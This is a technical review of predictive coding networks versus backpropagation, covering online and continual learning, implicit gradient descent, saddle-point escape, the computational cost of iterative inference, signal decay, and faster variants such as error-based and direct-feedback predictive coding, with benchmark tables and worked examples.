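High alignment doesn't guarantee useful learning, either. A network that trains only its last layer has perfect alignment on any single example, but its hidden layers learn nothing. In the small network with two outputs, stopping inference early improved alignment because it left the shared input weight almost unchanged.

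Better evidence comes from training nonlinear autoencoders on three sets of photographs. Predictive coding had the lower reconstruction error in all 18 configurations, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, and its advantage was larger in the deeper networks. On CIFAR-10, for example, an eight-layer network with a 256-unit bottleneck had an error of 0.059 with predictive coding and 0.153 with backpropagation. Each rule had its own tuned learning rate. However, the networks were trained for only 250 or 300 weight updates, so the results show that predictive coding learned faster early on, but not that it produces a better final model. On the largest images, the deep backpropagation networks had an error near 0.234 at every bottleneck width, which suggests that they had barely begun to learn. Each predictive coding update also took 100 inference steps.

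### Learning online and from changing tasks

Song and colleagues tested whether less interference helps in situations that animals face. Their standard network had 32 units in each hidden layer and classified FashionMNIST images. Each weight update followed up to 128 inference steps, although inference usually stopped after about 60. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each rule and repeated most experiments ten times. Predictive coding did better in all of these tests:

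| Test | Design |
|---|---|
| Online learning | One image per weight update instead of a batch |
| Continual learning | Two tasks with five classes each, sharing all weights and switching every four updates, for 84 updates |
| Changing environment | The meanings of five of the ten outputs shuffled every 64 passes through the data |
| Little data | Fewer training images per class |
| Deep network | 15 layers, 60 training images per class |
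| Reinforcement learning | Three simple control problems, such as balancing a pole |

In the online test, predictive coding learned faster and reached a lower minimum error. Its speed also depended less on batch size, whereas backpropagation needed batches to average out erratic weight changes. The advantage was especially large in the changing environment. In the depth experiments, the gap widened with more layers. The paper presents nearly all these results as graphs without stating how large the differences were.

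Tuning the learning rates separately makes the comparison fairer, but the baselines still have weaknesses. Song and colleagues used small networks because larger ones exceed 95% accuracy on FashionMNIST with either rule, leaving no room for a difference. They apparently used plain gradient descent in the fully connected networks, and mention the Adam optimiser only for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In that network, predictive coding updated the weights after each of its 16 inference steps, so they had backpropagation make 16 updates on each batch too, which is not how people normally train such networks. Predictive coding had the lower error, but this doesn't show that it would beat a conventional training run. Song and colleagues also selected learning rates by test error, which makes both methods' results somewhat optimistic.

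The river example concerns interference between two outputs for the same input, but forgetting an old task involves interference between different inputs. Reducing the first doesn't automatically prevent the second. Song and colleagues expect the brain to combine prospective configuration with separate mechanisms that protect older memories. Their continual-learning test lasted only 84 updates and did not include a backpropagation method designed to prevent forgetting.

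A more recent study, *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025), does compare such methods. In generative replay, a network produces examples resembling earlier tasks and trains on them alongside new data. The study reports that replay based on predictive coding retained earlier tasks an average of 15.3% better than replay based on backpropagation. This supports using predictive coding in continual learning, but it doesn't replicate the original experiment, because the benefit could come from better replayed examples rather than from less interference in the weight updates. *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* is closer to the original work, but Rafal Bogacz is a senior author of both. A direct replication by another group, with Adam and standard continual-learning methods among the baselines, would be much more informative.

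### Simulations of human and animal learning

Song and colleagues also compared the two rules with data from earlier experiments. In one, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. During training, a blue background came with a push in one direction and a red background with a push in the other. The researchers then showed the red background with the push that had gone with blue. This single red trial changed how people compensated on later blue trials.

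Backpropagation can't explain this in the simple network that Song and colleagues used. With a red background, the hidden unit for the blue context has zero activity, so its outgoing weights don't change. In a PCN, the familiar push raises that unit's activity through a connection learned in training, so its outgoing weights can change. Larger, fully connected networks gave the same result.

In another experiment, people chose between two options whose chances of paying off changed in opposite directions. After a loss, brain activity related to expected reward increased if the person switched to the other option. A PCN with one hidden unit reproduced this pattern, but a network trained by backpropagation did not. The paper also reports that prospective configuration explains conditioning experiments in which animals learn about an absent stimulus.

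The good fits are weak evidence on their own. In both human simulations, the researchers adjusted four parameters, including the scaling of the model's output, to match four average measurements. Backpropagation's failure is more informative, because backpropagation had the same freedom to fit the data. However, earlier Bayesian models had explained both human experiments by assuming that people infer a hidden state before they learn. The simulations show that a simple circuit could carry out this inference, but other circuits might too.

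### Implicit gradient descent

Alonso, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference Learning*, offer a different explanation for fast online learning. Ordinary gradient descent uses the gradient at the current weights, whereas implicit gradient descent uses the gradient at the weights that the update will produce:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) \quad\text{(explicit)}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \quad\text{(implicit)}.$$

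The new weights appear on both sides of the implicit equation, so one can't simply calculate the right-hand side. One can instead find weights that balance a low loss against a small change:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \frac{1}{2\alpha}\|\theta-\theta_t\|^2\Big].$$

Implicit steps are more stable than explicit ones. If the loss is $\tfrac12 c w^2$, with $c$ positive, an explicit step with learning rate $\alpha$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\alpha c$, so repeated steps diverge when $\alpha$ exceeds $2/c$. An implicit step divides $w$ by $1+\alpha c$, which moves it towards the minimum for every positive $\alpha$.

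Predictive coding approximates this because inference keeps the prediction errors small, and smaller errors require smaller weight changes. Dividing each weight update by the squared size of its input activity makes the relation easiest to see. In the one-latent-unit example, this rule gives the same weights as a full M-step, 1.8 and 2.22, which fit the target exactly.

Those weights are 0.83 away from the old ones. The smallest change that fits the target is 0.78, with weights of about 1.64 and 2.43. Inference would find it only if it weighted each squared error by the inverse of the squared activity feeding it. Standard inference weights all the errors equally, so it only comes close. Backpropagation also moves the weights in a good direction. With a learning rate of 0.175, it would fit the target with a change of about 0.78, but with a learning rate of 0.5, both weights would jump to 3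 and the prediction to 9. In this example, the implicit step mainly helps by protecting against a badly chosen learning rate.

Alonso and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for one example at a time if the weight update is normalised, the errors are weighted in a particular way and an extra penalty is applied to the activities. They call the version designed to follow this theory IL-prox. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units.

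| Method | Batch size 1, one pass through the data | Batch size 64, about 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, plain gradient descent | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Predictive coding, plain gradient descent | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| IL-prox | 42.1% | 49.8% |
| Backpropagation, Adam | 42.1% | 56.5% |
| Predictive coding, Adam | 40.7% | 54.1% |
| IL-prox, Adam | 42.8% | 55.6% |

When the networks trained on one example at a time, predictive coding beat backpropagation with plain gradient descent by 7 percentage points, but beat backpropagation with Adam by less than 2. With larger batches and longer training, backpropagation was clearly better with plain gradient descent and slightly better with Adam. Predictive coding's smaller lead over Adam in the single-example tests is a good reason to suspect that Song and colleagues' online results would also be less impressive against Adam.

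The stability results are stronger. After one pass through CIFAR-10, IL-prox was between 33% and 38% accurate at every learning rate from 0.01 to 100. The accuracy of a control that used the same normalised updates with backpropagated errors fell from 38% at a rate of 0.01 to about 12% at 2.5, so normalisation alone doesn't produce the stability. In both methods the learning rate sets only how far the output moves towards the target, so a rate of 100 is less extreme than it sounds. Ordinary predictive coding was also more stable than ordinary backpropagation, but over a much narrower range.

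### Inference as a trust-region step

A trust-region method reduces a loss while staying within a region around the current point where its approximation of the loss is reliable. *Understanding Predictive Coding as an Adaptive Trust-Region Method* (2023) interprets inference as such a method, in which the hidden errors limit how far the activities move towards the target. According to Innocenti, this shifts the weight gradient from backpropagation's direction towards a trust-region direction.

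In the one-latent-unit example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ has magnitude 4 at the forward-pass value, and the curvature is also 4. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and moves $z$ by $4/4 = 1$, to the value that explains the target. The hidden error adds 1 to the curvature, so inference moves $z$ by only $4/5 = 0.8$. The size of this move depends on curvature, which an ordinary gradient step ignores, even though the inference updates never compute a second derivative.

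Van Zwol and colleagues connect this account to implicit gradient descent and to quasi-Newton methods, which also use information about curvature. The trust-region theory predicts that predictive coding leaves saddle points faster than backpropagation. Experiments on small networks and deep chains supported the prediction, but only a later analysis explained the faster escape without approximating the energy.

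### Escaping flat saddle points

At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill. Gradient descent can leave a strict saddle fairly easily, because the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. A non-strict saddle has no downward curvature, so the downhill directions can be detected only from higher derivatives, and training can appear to stop nearby.

*Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* proves that inference turns many non-strict saddles of the loss into strict ones in linear networks. The most important case is the origin, where every weight is zero. For three weights in a chain, with input and target equal to 1, the loss and the equilibrated energy near the origin are approximately

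$$\mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac12 - w_1w_2w_3, \qquad E^* \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 w_3^2 - w_1w_2w_3 .$$

If all the weights are 0.01, backpropagation's downhill gradient for $w_3$ is 0.0001, while predictive coding's is about 0.01, a hundred times larger. In a chain of ten weights, backpropagation's gradient falls to $10^{-18}$, while predictive coding's stays at about 0.01.

The extra term, $-\tfrac12w_3^2$, comes from the growing output variance, which the energy does not penalise, rather than from better predictions. The exact negative log-likelihood would add about $\tfrac12w_3^2$, cancelling the extra term in this example. With larger targets, part of the extra term would remain, still allowing $w_3$ to grow. So the omission that makes weights grow too much in a generative model can help a supervised network start learning. Once $w_3$ has grown, stronger signals reach the earlier weights.

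The experiments started networks very close to the origin and used the same learning rate for both methods. PCNs left the saddle there much faster than networks trained with backpropagation on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, including with nonlinear and convolutional networks. In a matrix-completion task, they also quickly left other saddles where backpropagation slowed down. The proof doesn't cover all of these cases, but the results support the conjecture that every saddle of the equilibrated energy is strict.

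This is convincing evidence about the shape of the energy, but it doesn't show that predictive coding trains networks faster. Standard initialisations start further from the origin, especially in wide networks, and Adam and skip connections also help backpropagation escape. The same paper concludes that the claim of universally faster learning "may have been overstated". It also finds that, in linear chains, the lowest points of the equilibrated energy are flatter than those of the loss, which could explain why predictive coding often slows down late in training.

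*On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* finds a more serious problem with scaling up this advantage. The fast escape occurs in networks that are deeper than they are wide and use the standard parameterisation, which effectively starts them near the origin. A wider network therefore also has to be deeper to keep the advantage, but networks with this parameterisation become unstable as either width or depth grows. Residual connections help with depth, but they move the saddle away from the origin and so remove the advantage. The paper describes the fast-escape regime as the only one in which predictive coding had shown clear benefits over backpropagation. That seems too strong given the online-learning results, though those also come from small networks.

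Tests with more complete inference have not shown a general advantage in accuracy. *ePC* (Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues, 2026) used a faster method that reaches the same equilibrium as standard inference, and the method performed about as well as backpropagation across several architectures and datasets. But its first step sets each hidden error to backpropagation's value multiplied by the step size, so a short run with small steps stays close to backpropagation. Good accuracy in such a run is therefore weak evidence about whether settling fully helps.

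## The cost of iterative inference and ways to cut it

Settling the activities takes up almost all the computation in a predictive coding network (PCN), and on ordinary computers it makes training several times slower than backpropagation. Each inference step moves a signal by only one layer, and the step size must be small enough to keep inference stable, so very little of the output error reaches the early layers at first. Researchers have greatly reduced the number of steps, mostly by starting inference from better values or by sending the output error to every layer at once. The methods that save the most also give up some locality.

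### Counting the work

Nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. For each weight matrix, backpropagation needs one product in the forward pass, one to send derivatives back and one to compute the weight change. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* therefore uses the common estimate that a full update takes about as much computation as three forward passes. A single inference step in a PCN takes about as much as two, because it needs one product per matrix to compute the predictions and another to send the errors back.

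Pinchetti and colleagues use a measure more favourable to predictive coding. They assume that all the layers of a PCN can compute at the same time, and count only the multiplications that must run in sequence. With $L$ weight matrices and $T$ inference steps, predictive coding needs $2T$ such multiplications and backpropagation needs $2L-1$. By this measure, the two take about the same time when the number of inference steps equals the depth.

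The table shows this calculation for ten weight matrices. The $2T$ formula omits the forward pass that usually starts inference, so the first row includes ten extra multiplications for it.

| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding, 10 steps | Predictive coding, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in sequence, with all layers in parallel | 19 | 30 | 110 |
| All matrix products, including the weight update | 29 | 220 | 980 |

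So even with perfect parallelism, ten inference steps take about 1.5 times as long as backpropagation. Ten steps would also be few for this network, since Pinchetti and colleagues put the average in the literature at about five steps per layer.

The estimate also holds only on hardware that runs all the layers at once. Current software for GPUs, the usual processors for training neural networks, mostly handles the layers one after another, so the second row of the table is a better guide there. If the number of steps grows in proportion to depth, the total work then grows with the square of the depth.

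*Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* reports timings for VGG-9, a convolutional network with nine layers of weights. One pass through CIFAR-10 took 34 seconds with predictive coding, at one inference step per layer, and 7 seconds with backpropagation. For a small fully connected network, the two methods took about the same time because fixed overheads accounted for most of it.

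It isn't obvious that predictive coding saves memory on a GPU either, because a PCN has to keep every layer's activity until inference ends.

A more basic problem is that $T = L$ is close to the minimum for the first layer to learn anything. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* proves that parallelism cannot shorten the time the output error needs to reach that layer. Inference usually takes much longer than this to converge. The estimate of equal times therefore compares a finished backpropagation gradient with inference that has only just begun in the early layers. The paper concludes that the variants it examines are provably slower than backpropagation on the same problem.

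This proof assumes that inference starts from a forward pass and that each layer exchanges signals only with its neighbours. Most of the methods for speeding up inference drop at least one of these assumptions.

### Why inference can't just take bigger steps

In the example with one latent unit, where the curvature is 5, inference diverges when the step size is above 0.4. At a step size of 0.5, $z$ goes from 1 to 3, then 0, then 4.5, while the energy rises from 2 to 4, then 8.5, then 18.6.

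A deeper network is harder to tune because its energy curves by different amounts in different directions, and one step size has to work for all of them. The most sharply curved direction limits the step size, and the least curved direction then determines how long inference takes.

A chain of $L$ weights that all equal 1, with both ends clamped, shows how bad this gets. Its matrix of second derivatives has 2 on the diagonal and $-1$ beside it, so its curvatures are

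$$2 - 2\cos\!\left(\frac{k\pi}{L}\right), \qquad k = 1,\dots,L-1 .$$

The largest eigenvalue is close to 4 in any deep chain, which limits the step size to about 0.5. The smallest is roughly $\pi^2/L^2$. The last column of the table gives the number of steps needed, at the best possible step size, to reduce the slowest-shrinking part of the remaining distance by a factor of 100.

| Weights in the chain | Smallest curvature | Largest curvature | Steps |
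|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.382 | 3.62 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 3.90 | 92 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 3.98 | 372 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 3.99 | 1,492 |

Doubling the depth quadruples the number of steps. A computer that handles the layers one at a time also does twice as much computation per step, so the total computation increases eightfold. These weights are close to the best case. Innocenti finds that in PCNs more generally, the gap between steep and flat directions grows with width, training and especially depth.

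### Signal decay

Small steps also weaken the output error on its way back. After feedforward initialisation, the first signal to reach a layer $k$ steps from the output is scaled by $\beta^k$, leaving aside the weights and activation slopes. Goemaere and colleagues call this exponential signal decay and argue that it explains much of the trouble with deep PCNs. Rounding makes it worse, because standard 32-bit numbers hold only about seven or eight significant digits. If an activity is 1 and the change is a billionth, the computer still stores 1. With step sizes from 0.01 to 0.1, the signal falls below this limit within four to eight layers. A layer can then have a non-zero error and still fail to change the activity of the layer before it. In simulations of a 20-layer network, the signal travelled in jumps, with longer and longer pauses between them. Using 64-bit numbers shortened the pauses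 but did not remove them.

However, the first signal to arrive is not the whole signal. More follows at every step, and Goemaere and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the total. They assume that the predictions stay fixed during inference and that every layer passes signals back unchanged. The size of the error $k$ layers from the output after $t$ steps is then proportional to

$$\binom{t}{k}\,\beta^k(1-\beta)^{t-k} .$$

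The binomial coefficient is the number of ways a signal can make $k$ moves in $t$ steps. For $\beta = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, the formula gives these values.

| Inference steps | Error ten layers from the output, relative to the output error at the start |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000000001 |
| 20 | 0.000006 |
| 50 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.13 |

The signal peaks after about $k/\beta$ steps, 100 in this case. This delay grows only in proportion to depth, so the model doesn't support the paper's statement that standard inference needs exponentially many steps to reach equilibrium. Ill-conditioning can still make the number of steps enormous, as it does in the paper's nonlinear experiments. But the exponential decay mainly harms short runs, where the number of steps is close to the depth, and many PCN experiments use runs of about that length.

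The damage can be hard to notice. Activities near the input may look settled when no signal has reached them yet. Accuracy can also stay high, because untrained layers do little harm if they pass their input along mostly intact. Goemaere and colleagues used standard predictive coding to train a 20-layer fully connected network whose starting weights preserve the size of signals. It reached 84.9% accuracy on FashionMNIST, even though the first few layers of an untrained network of this design received no usable signal in 64 steps. In a 128-layer network with skip connections and specially scaled weights, more than 80 layers received nothing in 128 steps.

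They also suggest that signal decay could bias what the early layers learn, because only examples with large output errors, such as difficult or mislabelled images, may produce a signal strong enough to reach those layers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

### Error-based predictive coding

Goemaere and colleagues' solution is to run inference on the errors instead of the activities. Their method, error-based predictive coding, treats each hidden activity as something to compute from the errors:

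$$x_l = f(W_l x_{l-1}) + \epsilon_l, \qquad l = 1,\dots,L-1 .$$

The output prediction $\hat{y}$ now depends on the input and on every hidden error, because a nudge to one layer changes all the layers after it. The energy is the same as before, but its free variables are the errors:

$$E(\epsilon) = \tfrac12\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\|\epsilon_l\|^2 + \tfrac12\|y - \hat{y}(x_0,\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_{L-1})\|^2 .$$

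Training on one example then works like this.

1. Set all the hidden errors to zero.
2. Run a forward pass, adding each layer's current error to its prediction.
3. Run a backward pass to find $g_l$, the derivative of the output loss with respect to each error.
4. Update every error with $\epsilon_l \leftarrow \epsilon_l - \beta(\epsilon_l + g_l)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the errors settle, then change the weights with the usual local rule.

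The backward pass carries the output error to every layer before the step size is applied, so the step size scales each signal only once, regardless of how many layers the signal has crossed.

In a chain with three weights of 1, an input of 1 and a target of 4, the forward pass sets both hidden activities to 1 and leaves an output error of 3. The equilibrium activities are 2 and 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, one step of standard inference moves the second hidden unit to 1.3 and leaves the first at 1. After another step, the first unit has only reached 1.03. One step of error-based inference gives both units an error of 0.3, which puts the activities at 1.3 and 1.6.

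With error-based inference, a linear network with one output can reach equilibrium in a single step of size $1/s$, where $s$ is the factor that relates the loss to the equilibrated energy. Its equilibrium errors are backpropagation's derivatives with the sign reversed, divided by $s$, and the first step sets the errors to the same sign-reversed derivatives times the step size $\beta$. For the chain of 20 unit weights, $s$ is 20, so one step of size 0.05 reaches the equilibrium that standard inference hasn't fully reached after 372 steps. The stability limit on the step size is now $2/s$, so deeper networks generally need smaller steps. Networks with several outputs or nonlinear layers need more than one step.

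### Why the equilibrium stays the same

For fixed weights and a fixed input, each set of activities corresponds to exactly one set of errors. Subtracting the predictions from the activities gives the errors, and running the forward pass with the errors added recovers the activities. The energy is the same at corresponding points, so switching from activities to errors can't create or remove a minimum.

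Goemaere and colleagues also prove this with derivatives. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the activities with respect to the errors. An error affects its own layer one for one and has no effect on earlier layers. $J$ is therefore triangular with ones on its diagonal, and it always has an inverse. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla_\epsilon E = J^{\top}\nabla_x E ,$$

so one is zero exactly when the other is. At such a point the second-derivative matrices are related by $H_\epsilon = J^{\top}H_xJ$. This preserves the number of upward- and downward-curving directions, so minima stay minima and saddle points stay saddle points.

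Error-based inference takes a different path to equilibrium. The activities follow $-JJ^{\top}\nabla_x E$ instead of $-\nabla_x E$, which still lowers $E$, but the matrix $JJ^{\top}$ changes the direction and speed of each step. In a nonlinear network with several minima, the two methods could in principle reach different ones, though Goemaere and colleagues saw no sign of this in their experiments. Because the paths differ, their method can't be used to study how the activities of a standard PCN change over time.

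Only the weight update remains local, because inference now needs a backward pass through all the later layers to compute $g_l$. This pass uses the same software as backpropagation. The layers have to be processed in sequence, and the feedback needs the transposed weights of the whole network. Goemaere and colleagues accept that no brain or analog circuit could run the method directly, and offer it as a way to simulate PCNs that such hardware might one day run. In their software, a step takes only 5% to 20% longer than a standard inference step, because the standard version gains little from parallelism.

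### How much faster it settles

Goemaere and colleagues compared the two inference methods on a linear network, because its exact equilibrium can be calculated. The network had 20 layers of weights and 128 units in each hidden layer. They first trained it on MNIST with backpropagation, to 84.5% accuracy, so that both methods would use the same weights and neither would be favored. They then tuned the step size for each method and measured the distance to the exact equilibrium on 64 images.

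Standard and error-based inference both converged to the correct activities, but error-based inference was over 100 times faster. Standard inference took about 30 steps to carry a signal across nine layers and nearly 100 to carry it across the whole network. Error-based inference had converged well before then. The comparison is fair to standard inference, which used a much larger step size (0.3 against 0.05).

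The gap was wider in 20-layer nonlinear networks, where standard inference needed more than 100,000 steps to converge properly. The error-based method was about 10,000 times faster in its most favourable case, with a squared-error loss and images that were hard to classify. These networks have no formula for the exact equilibrium, so Goemaere and colleagues used the error-based method's end point as the reference, which they acknowledge favours their method. Both methods were slower on images that the network already classified well, because these left almost no output error to propagate.

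### Accuracy on image classifiers

Goemaere and colleagues then trained convolutional networks of increasing depth, including ResNet-18, which has skip connections. The table gives their test accuracy in percent for both common losses, averaged over five runs.

| Network and dataset | Error-based, squared error | Standard, squared error | Backpropagation, squared error | Error-based, cross-entropy | Standard, cross-entropy | Backpropagation, cross-entropy |
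|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5, CIFAR-10 | 88.7 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 84.7 | 88.0 |
| VGG-7, CIFAR-10 | 89.0 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 78.0 | 89.6 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 78.6 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 53.7 | 92.4 | 91.7 | 43.2 | 91.9 |
| VGG-5, CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 50.4 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 63.8 |
| VGG-7, CIFAR-100 | 66.6 | 42.9 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 65.1 |
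| VGG-9, CIFAR-100 | 61.4 | 45.7 | 66.3 | 60.7 | 54.2 | 61.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 68.5 | 22.8 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 16.0 | 71.5 |

Goemaere and colleagues took the standard method's ResNet-18 figures from the 2024 benchmark of predictive coding networks because ResNet-18 was unstable in their own runs.

Error-based predictive coding beat the standard method in every row, by as much as 53 percentage points. It came within about two points of backpropagation in most cases, but was five to seven points behind in two of the CIFAR-100 comparisons. It had no such advantage over standard predictive coding on small fully connected networks. A four-layer network trained on FashionMNIST with squared-error loss scored 87.0% with error-based predictive coding, 88.0% with standard predictive coding and 88.8% with backpropagation.

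In these convolutional experiments, error-based inference ran for only five steps with a step size of 0.001, so it stayed very close to backpropagation. In the example with one latent unit, the same settings would move $z$ from 1 to only 1.02, although its equilibrium is 1.8. The change in $w_2$ would be about 2, as in backpropagation. The change in $w_1$ would be 0.02, which has the same sign as backpropagation's 4 but is 200 times smaller. Goemaere and colleagues trained the weights with Adam, which largely cancels such differences in scale.

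Goemaere and colleagues fixed the number and size of inference steps in the convolutional networks but searched over both in the fully connected networks, mostly ending up with four small steps. They report that their experiments consistently led to settings that approximate backpropagation. Their method removes the main technical obstacle to testing deep PCNs at equilibrium, but these experiments don't include that test.

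Short runs also keep training times reasonable. Training VGG-9 on CIFAR-10 took 9 minutes with the error-based method, 17 with standard predictive coding and 3 with backpropagation. ResNet-18 took 29 minutes with the error-based method and 6 with backpropagation. Each error-based step includes a forward and a backward pass, so the method can't be faster than backpropagation on the same hardware.

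### Other ways to save steps

Several other methods keep the activities as the free variables and change something else.

| Method | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental predictive coding | When the weights change | A weight update at every inference step |
| Hybrid predictive coding | Where the activities start, using a learned guess | A second set of weights |
| Average initialisation | Where the activities start, using earlier examples of the same class | Labels, and batches arranged by class |
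| Direct feedback | The weights, just before inference | Connections from the output to every hidden layer |

Incremental predictive coding changes the weights after every inference step, so they start to improve before the activities have settled. If the same examples stay in the network throughout training, their activities can carry over from one update to the next and eventually get close to equilibrium. This doesn't work with small batches, because each batch brings different examples. According to *Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment*, the method only partly solves the problem of delayed errors, and only with full-batch training.

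It also requires more computation per example. With VGG-9, it took 69 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10, about twice as long as standard predictive coding with the same number of inference steps. But it was more accurate, at 79.0% compared with 75.3%.

### Learned first guesses

People can recognise many objects within about 150 milliseconds, which leaves little time for repeated cycles of inference. *Hybrid Predictive Coding* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a network that predicts images from their causes. Such a network would normally have to settle before it could identify an image, so the paper adds a second set of weights that runs from the image towards the causes and gives an initial estimate of the activities in one pass. Ordinary inference then refines the estimate.

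The extra weights learn to predict the activities that inference settles on, using the same kind of local error-driven rule as the rest of the network. This initial guess should be nearly right for familiar images and need little correction, while unfamiliar or ambiguous images leave larger errors, so inference runs for more steps. Tschantz and colleagues report that the guesses reduce the number of iterations needed for accurate inference, and that the network learns faster and from less data than a standard PCN.

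If inference stops early, the extra weights learn to predict an unfinished result as their initial guess. The guess can still improve, because the next round of inference starts from it and can get a little further. But in the experiments with Langevin predictive coding, an encoder trained only to match the results of noisy inference got worse as training went on.

### Starting from the average of a class

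For supervised networks, Pinchetti and colleagues first compared the usual starting values for the activities on a five-layer FashionMNIST classifier. Setting them with a forward pass was clearly best when there were few inference steps, and it was the only option that trained the network at all in very short runs. Keeping the activities from the previous batch worked better than starting from zero or random values, even though those activities came from different images. With 100 steps, all the methods reached similar accuracy.

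Besides signal decay, a forward pass has two other drawbacks. It discards the results of inference on the previous batch, and it isn't possible in networks with loops.

Their alternative, average initialisation, puts each class in the same positions in every batch. The later hidden layers for a new image of a shoe start from the average settled activities of the shoes in the previous batch. The earlier layers still start from a forward pass, because their activities depend more on the particular image. The best split between earlier and later layers was a little past the middle of the network. The averaged values already reflect the label, so the hidden layers have errors from the first step.

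The table shows test accuracy in percent. The first two rows are for five-layer fully connected networks, and the others are for AlexNet, an older convolutional network. KMNIST is a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters. All the PCNs used few inference steps, close to their depth.

| Dataset | Backpropagation | Predictive coding, forward pass | Predictive coding, class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
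| FashionMNIST | 89.6 | 88.5 | 89.8 |
| KMNIST | 92.4 | 92.1 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.8 | 66.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, a quarter of the data | 64.4 | 63.8 | 66.1 |

On CIFAR-10, starting inference from a better initial state almost eliminated the gap between predictive coding and backpropagation. It also let the network train with fewer inference steps than it had layers. The network sometimes reached a given accuracy with about a tenth as many sequential multiplications as a predictive coding network that started from a forward pass.

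That saving assumes all the layers run in parallel, so the time saved on a real GPU could be quite different. The method also depends on a modest number of classes. These experiments used batches of 200 images, so if a dataset had 1,000 classes, most of them would be missing from any given batch. Pinchetti and colleagues' trainable memory, which gave good image reconstructions after three steps, doesn't need labels but adds parameters. At test time the classifiers still use an ordinary forward pass, since the label is unknown.

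### Direct feedback before inference

*Accelerated Predictive Coding Networks via Direct Kolen-Pollack Feedback Alignment* goes further and reduces inference to one step. A matrix $\Psi_l$ connects the output error directly to each hidden layer. After the forward pass, every hidden layer makes a preliminary weight change:

$$\Delta W_l = \alpha\big[f'(a_l)\odot\Psi_l\,\epsilon_L\big]\,x_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

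The activities still have their old forward-pass values, but the new weights predict slightly different ones, so every layer has a non-zero error as soon as inference begins. The network then takes one activity step and updates its weights again with the standard rule. The feedback matrices are also updated, by $\Delta\Psi_l = \alpha\,x_l\epsilon_L^{\top}$, which in theory brings them closer to the combined effect of the weights between layer $l$ and the output.

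With plain gradient descent, nearly all the change in $w_1$ in the example with one latent unit comes from direct feedback, and predictive coding makes a small correction. Let the feedback weight be 2, to match $w_2$, and let the learning rate and step size both be 0.1. The preliminary update changes $w_1$ from 1 to 1.4. The hidden error is then $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, which on its own would reduce $w_1$. One inference step moves $z$ to 1.436 and the hidden error to 0.036, so the final update adds only 0.0036 to $w_1$.

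That correction still seems to matter in larger networks. On CIFAR-100, VGG-7 scored 50.4% with the combined method and 37.0% with direct feedback alone. The paper explains the difference by showing that the inference step improves the match between feedback and forward weights.

The table gives results for VGG-9. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. The accuracies for standard predictive coding, incremental predictive coding and backpropagation come from the 2024 benchmark.

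| | Standard predictive coding | Incremental | Direct feedback and one step | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 75.3% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 39.6% | 44.8% | 53.8% | 65.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet accuracy | 21.8% | 26.3% | 35.0% | 45.5% |
| Seconds per pass, CIFAR-10 | 34 | 69 | 12 | 7 |
| Seconds per pass, Tiny ImageNet | 158 | 303 | 54 | 38 |

Direct feedback made training about three times faster than standard predictive coding and improved accuracy on all three datasets, but its accuracy was still 8 to 12 percentage points below backpropagation's. A variant that moves the output only part of the way towards its target did better on both CIFAR datasets, though not on Tiny ImageNet.

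The paper says that the method reduces the time for errors to propagate from $O(L)$ to $O(1)$, so it no longer grows with depth. The forward pass still goes through the layers in order, so the total time per example does grow with depth. The timings include no speedup from running layers in parallel, because the overhead of ordinary parallel code in PyTorch cancelled the gain. With the long-range connections, the learning rule is also "local" only in a looser sense, since every hidden layer needs the full output error.

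### Would analog hardware settle at once?

All this computation comes from simulating inference one step at a time. In an analog circuit, voltages could represent the activities and errors, and the circuit would move towards low energy by itself. Goemaere and colleagues argue that such a chip could do the equivalent of millions of iterations per second on very little power, and they describe physical settling as nearly instantaneous "regardless of network depth". Signal decay would then be brief, and standard predictive coding would suit the hardware better than their error-based method.

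The argument is good as far as speed goes, but the independence from depth looks wrong. In the limit of infinitely small steps, their own formula for the error $k$ layers from the output becomes

$$\frac{\tau^k}{k!}\,e^{-\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is time measured in units of the circuit's basic response time. This peaks at $\tau = k$, so the signal takes ten times as long to peak ten layers back as one layer back. Full settling depends even more on depth. In the chain of 20 unit weights, the slowest part of the distance to equilibrium takes about 190 response times to shrink a hundredfold. With 100 weights it takes about 4,700. If the response time were one microsecond, that would be 0.19 milliseconds for the shorter chain and 4.7 for the longer one. This is fast, but depth still matters.

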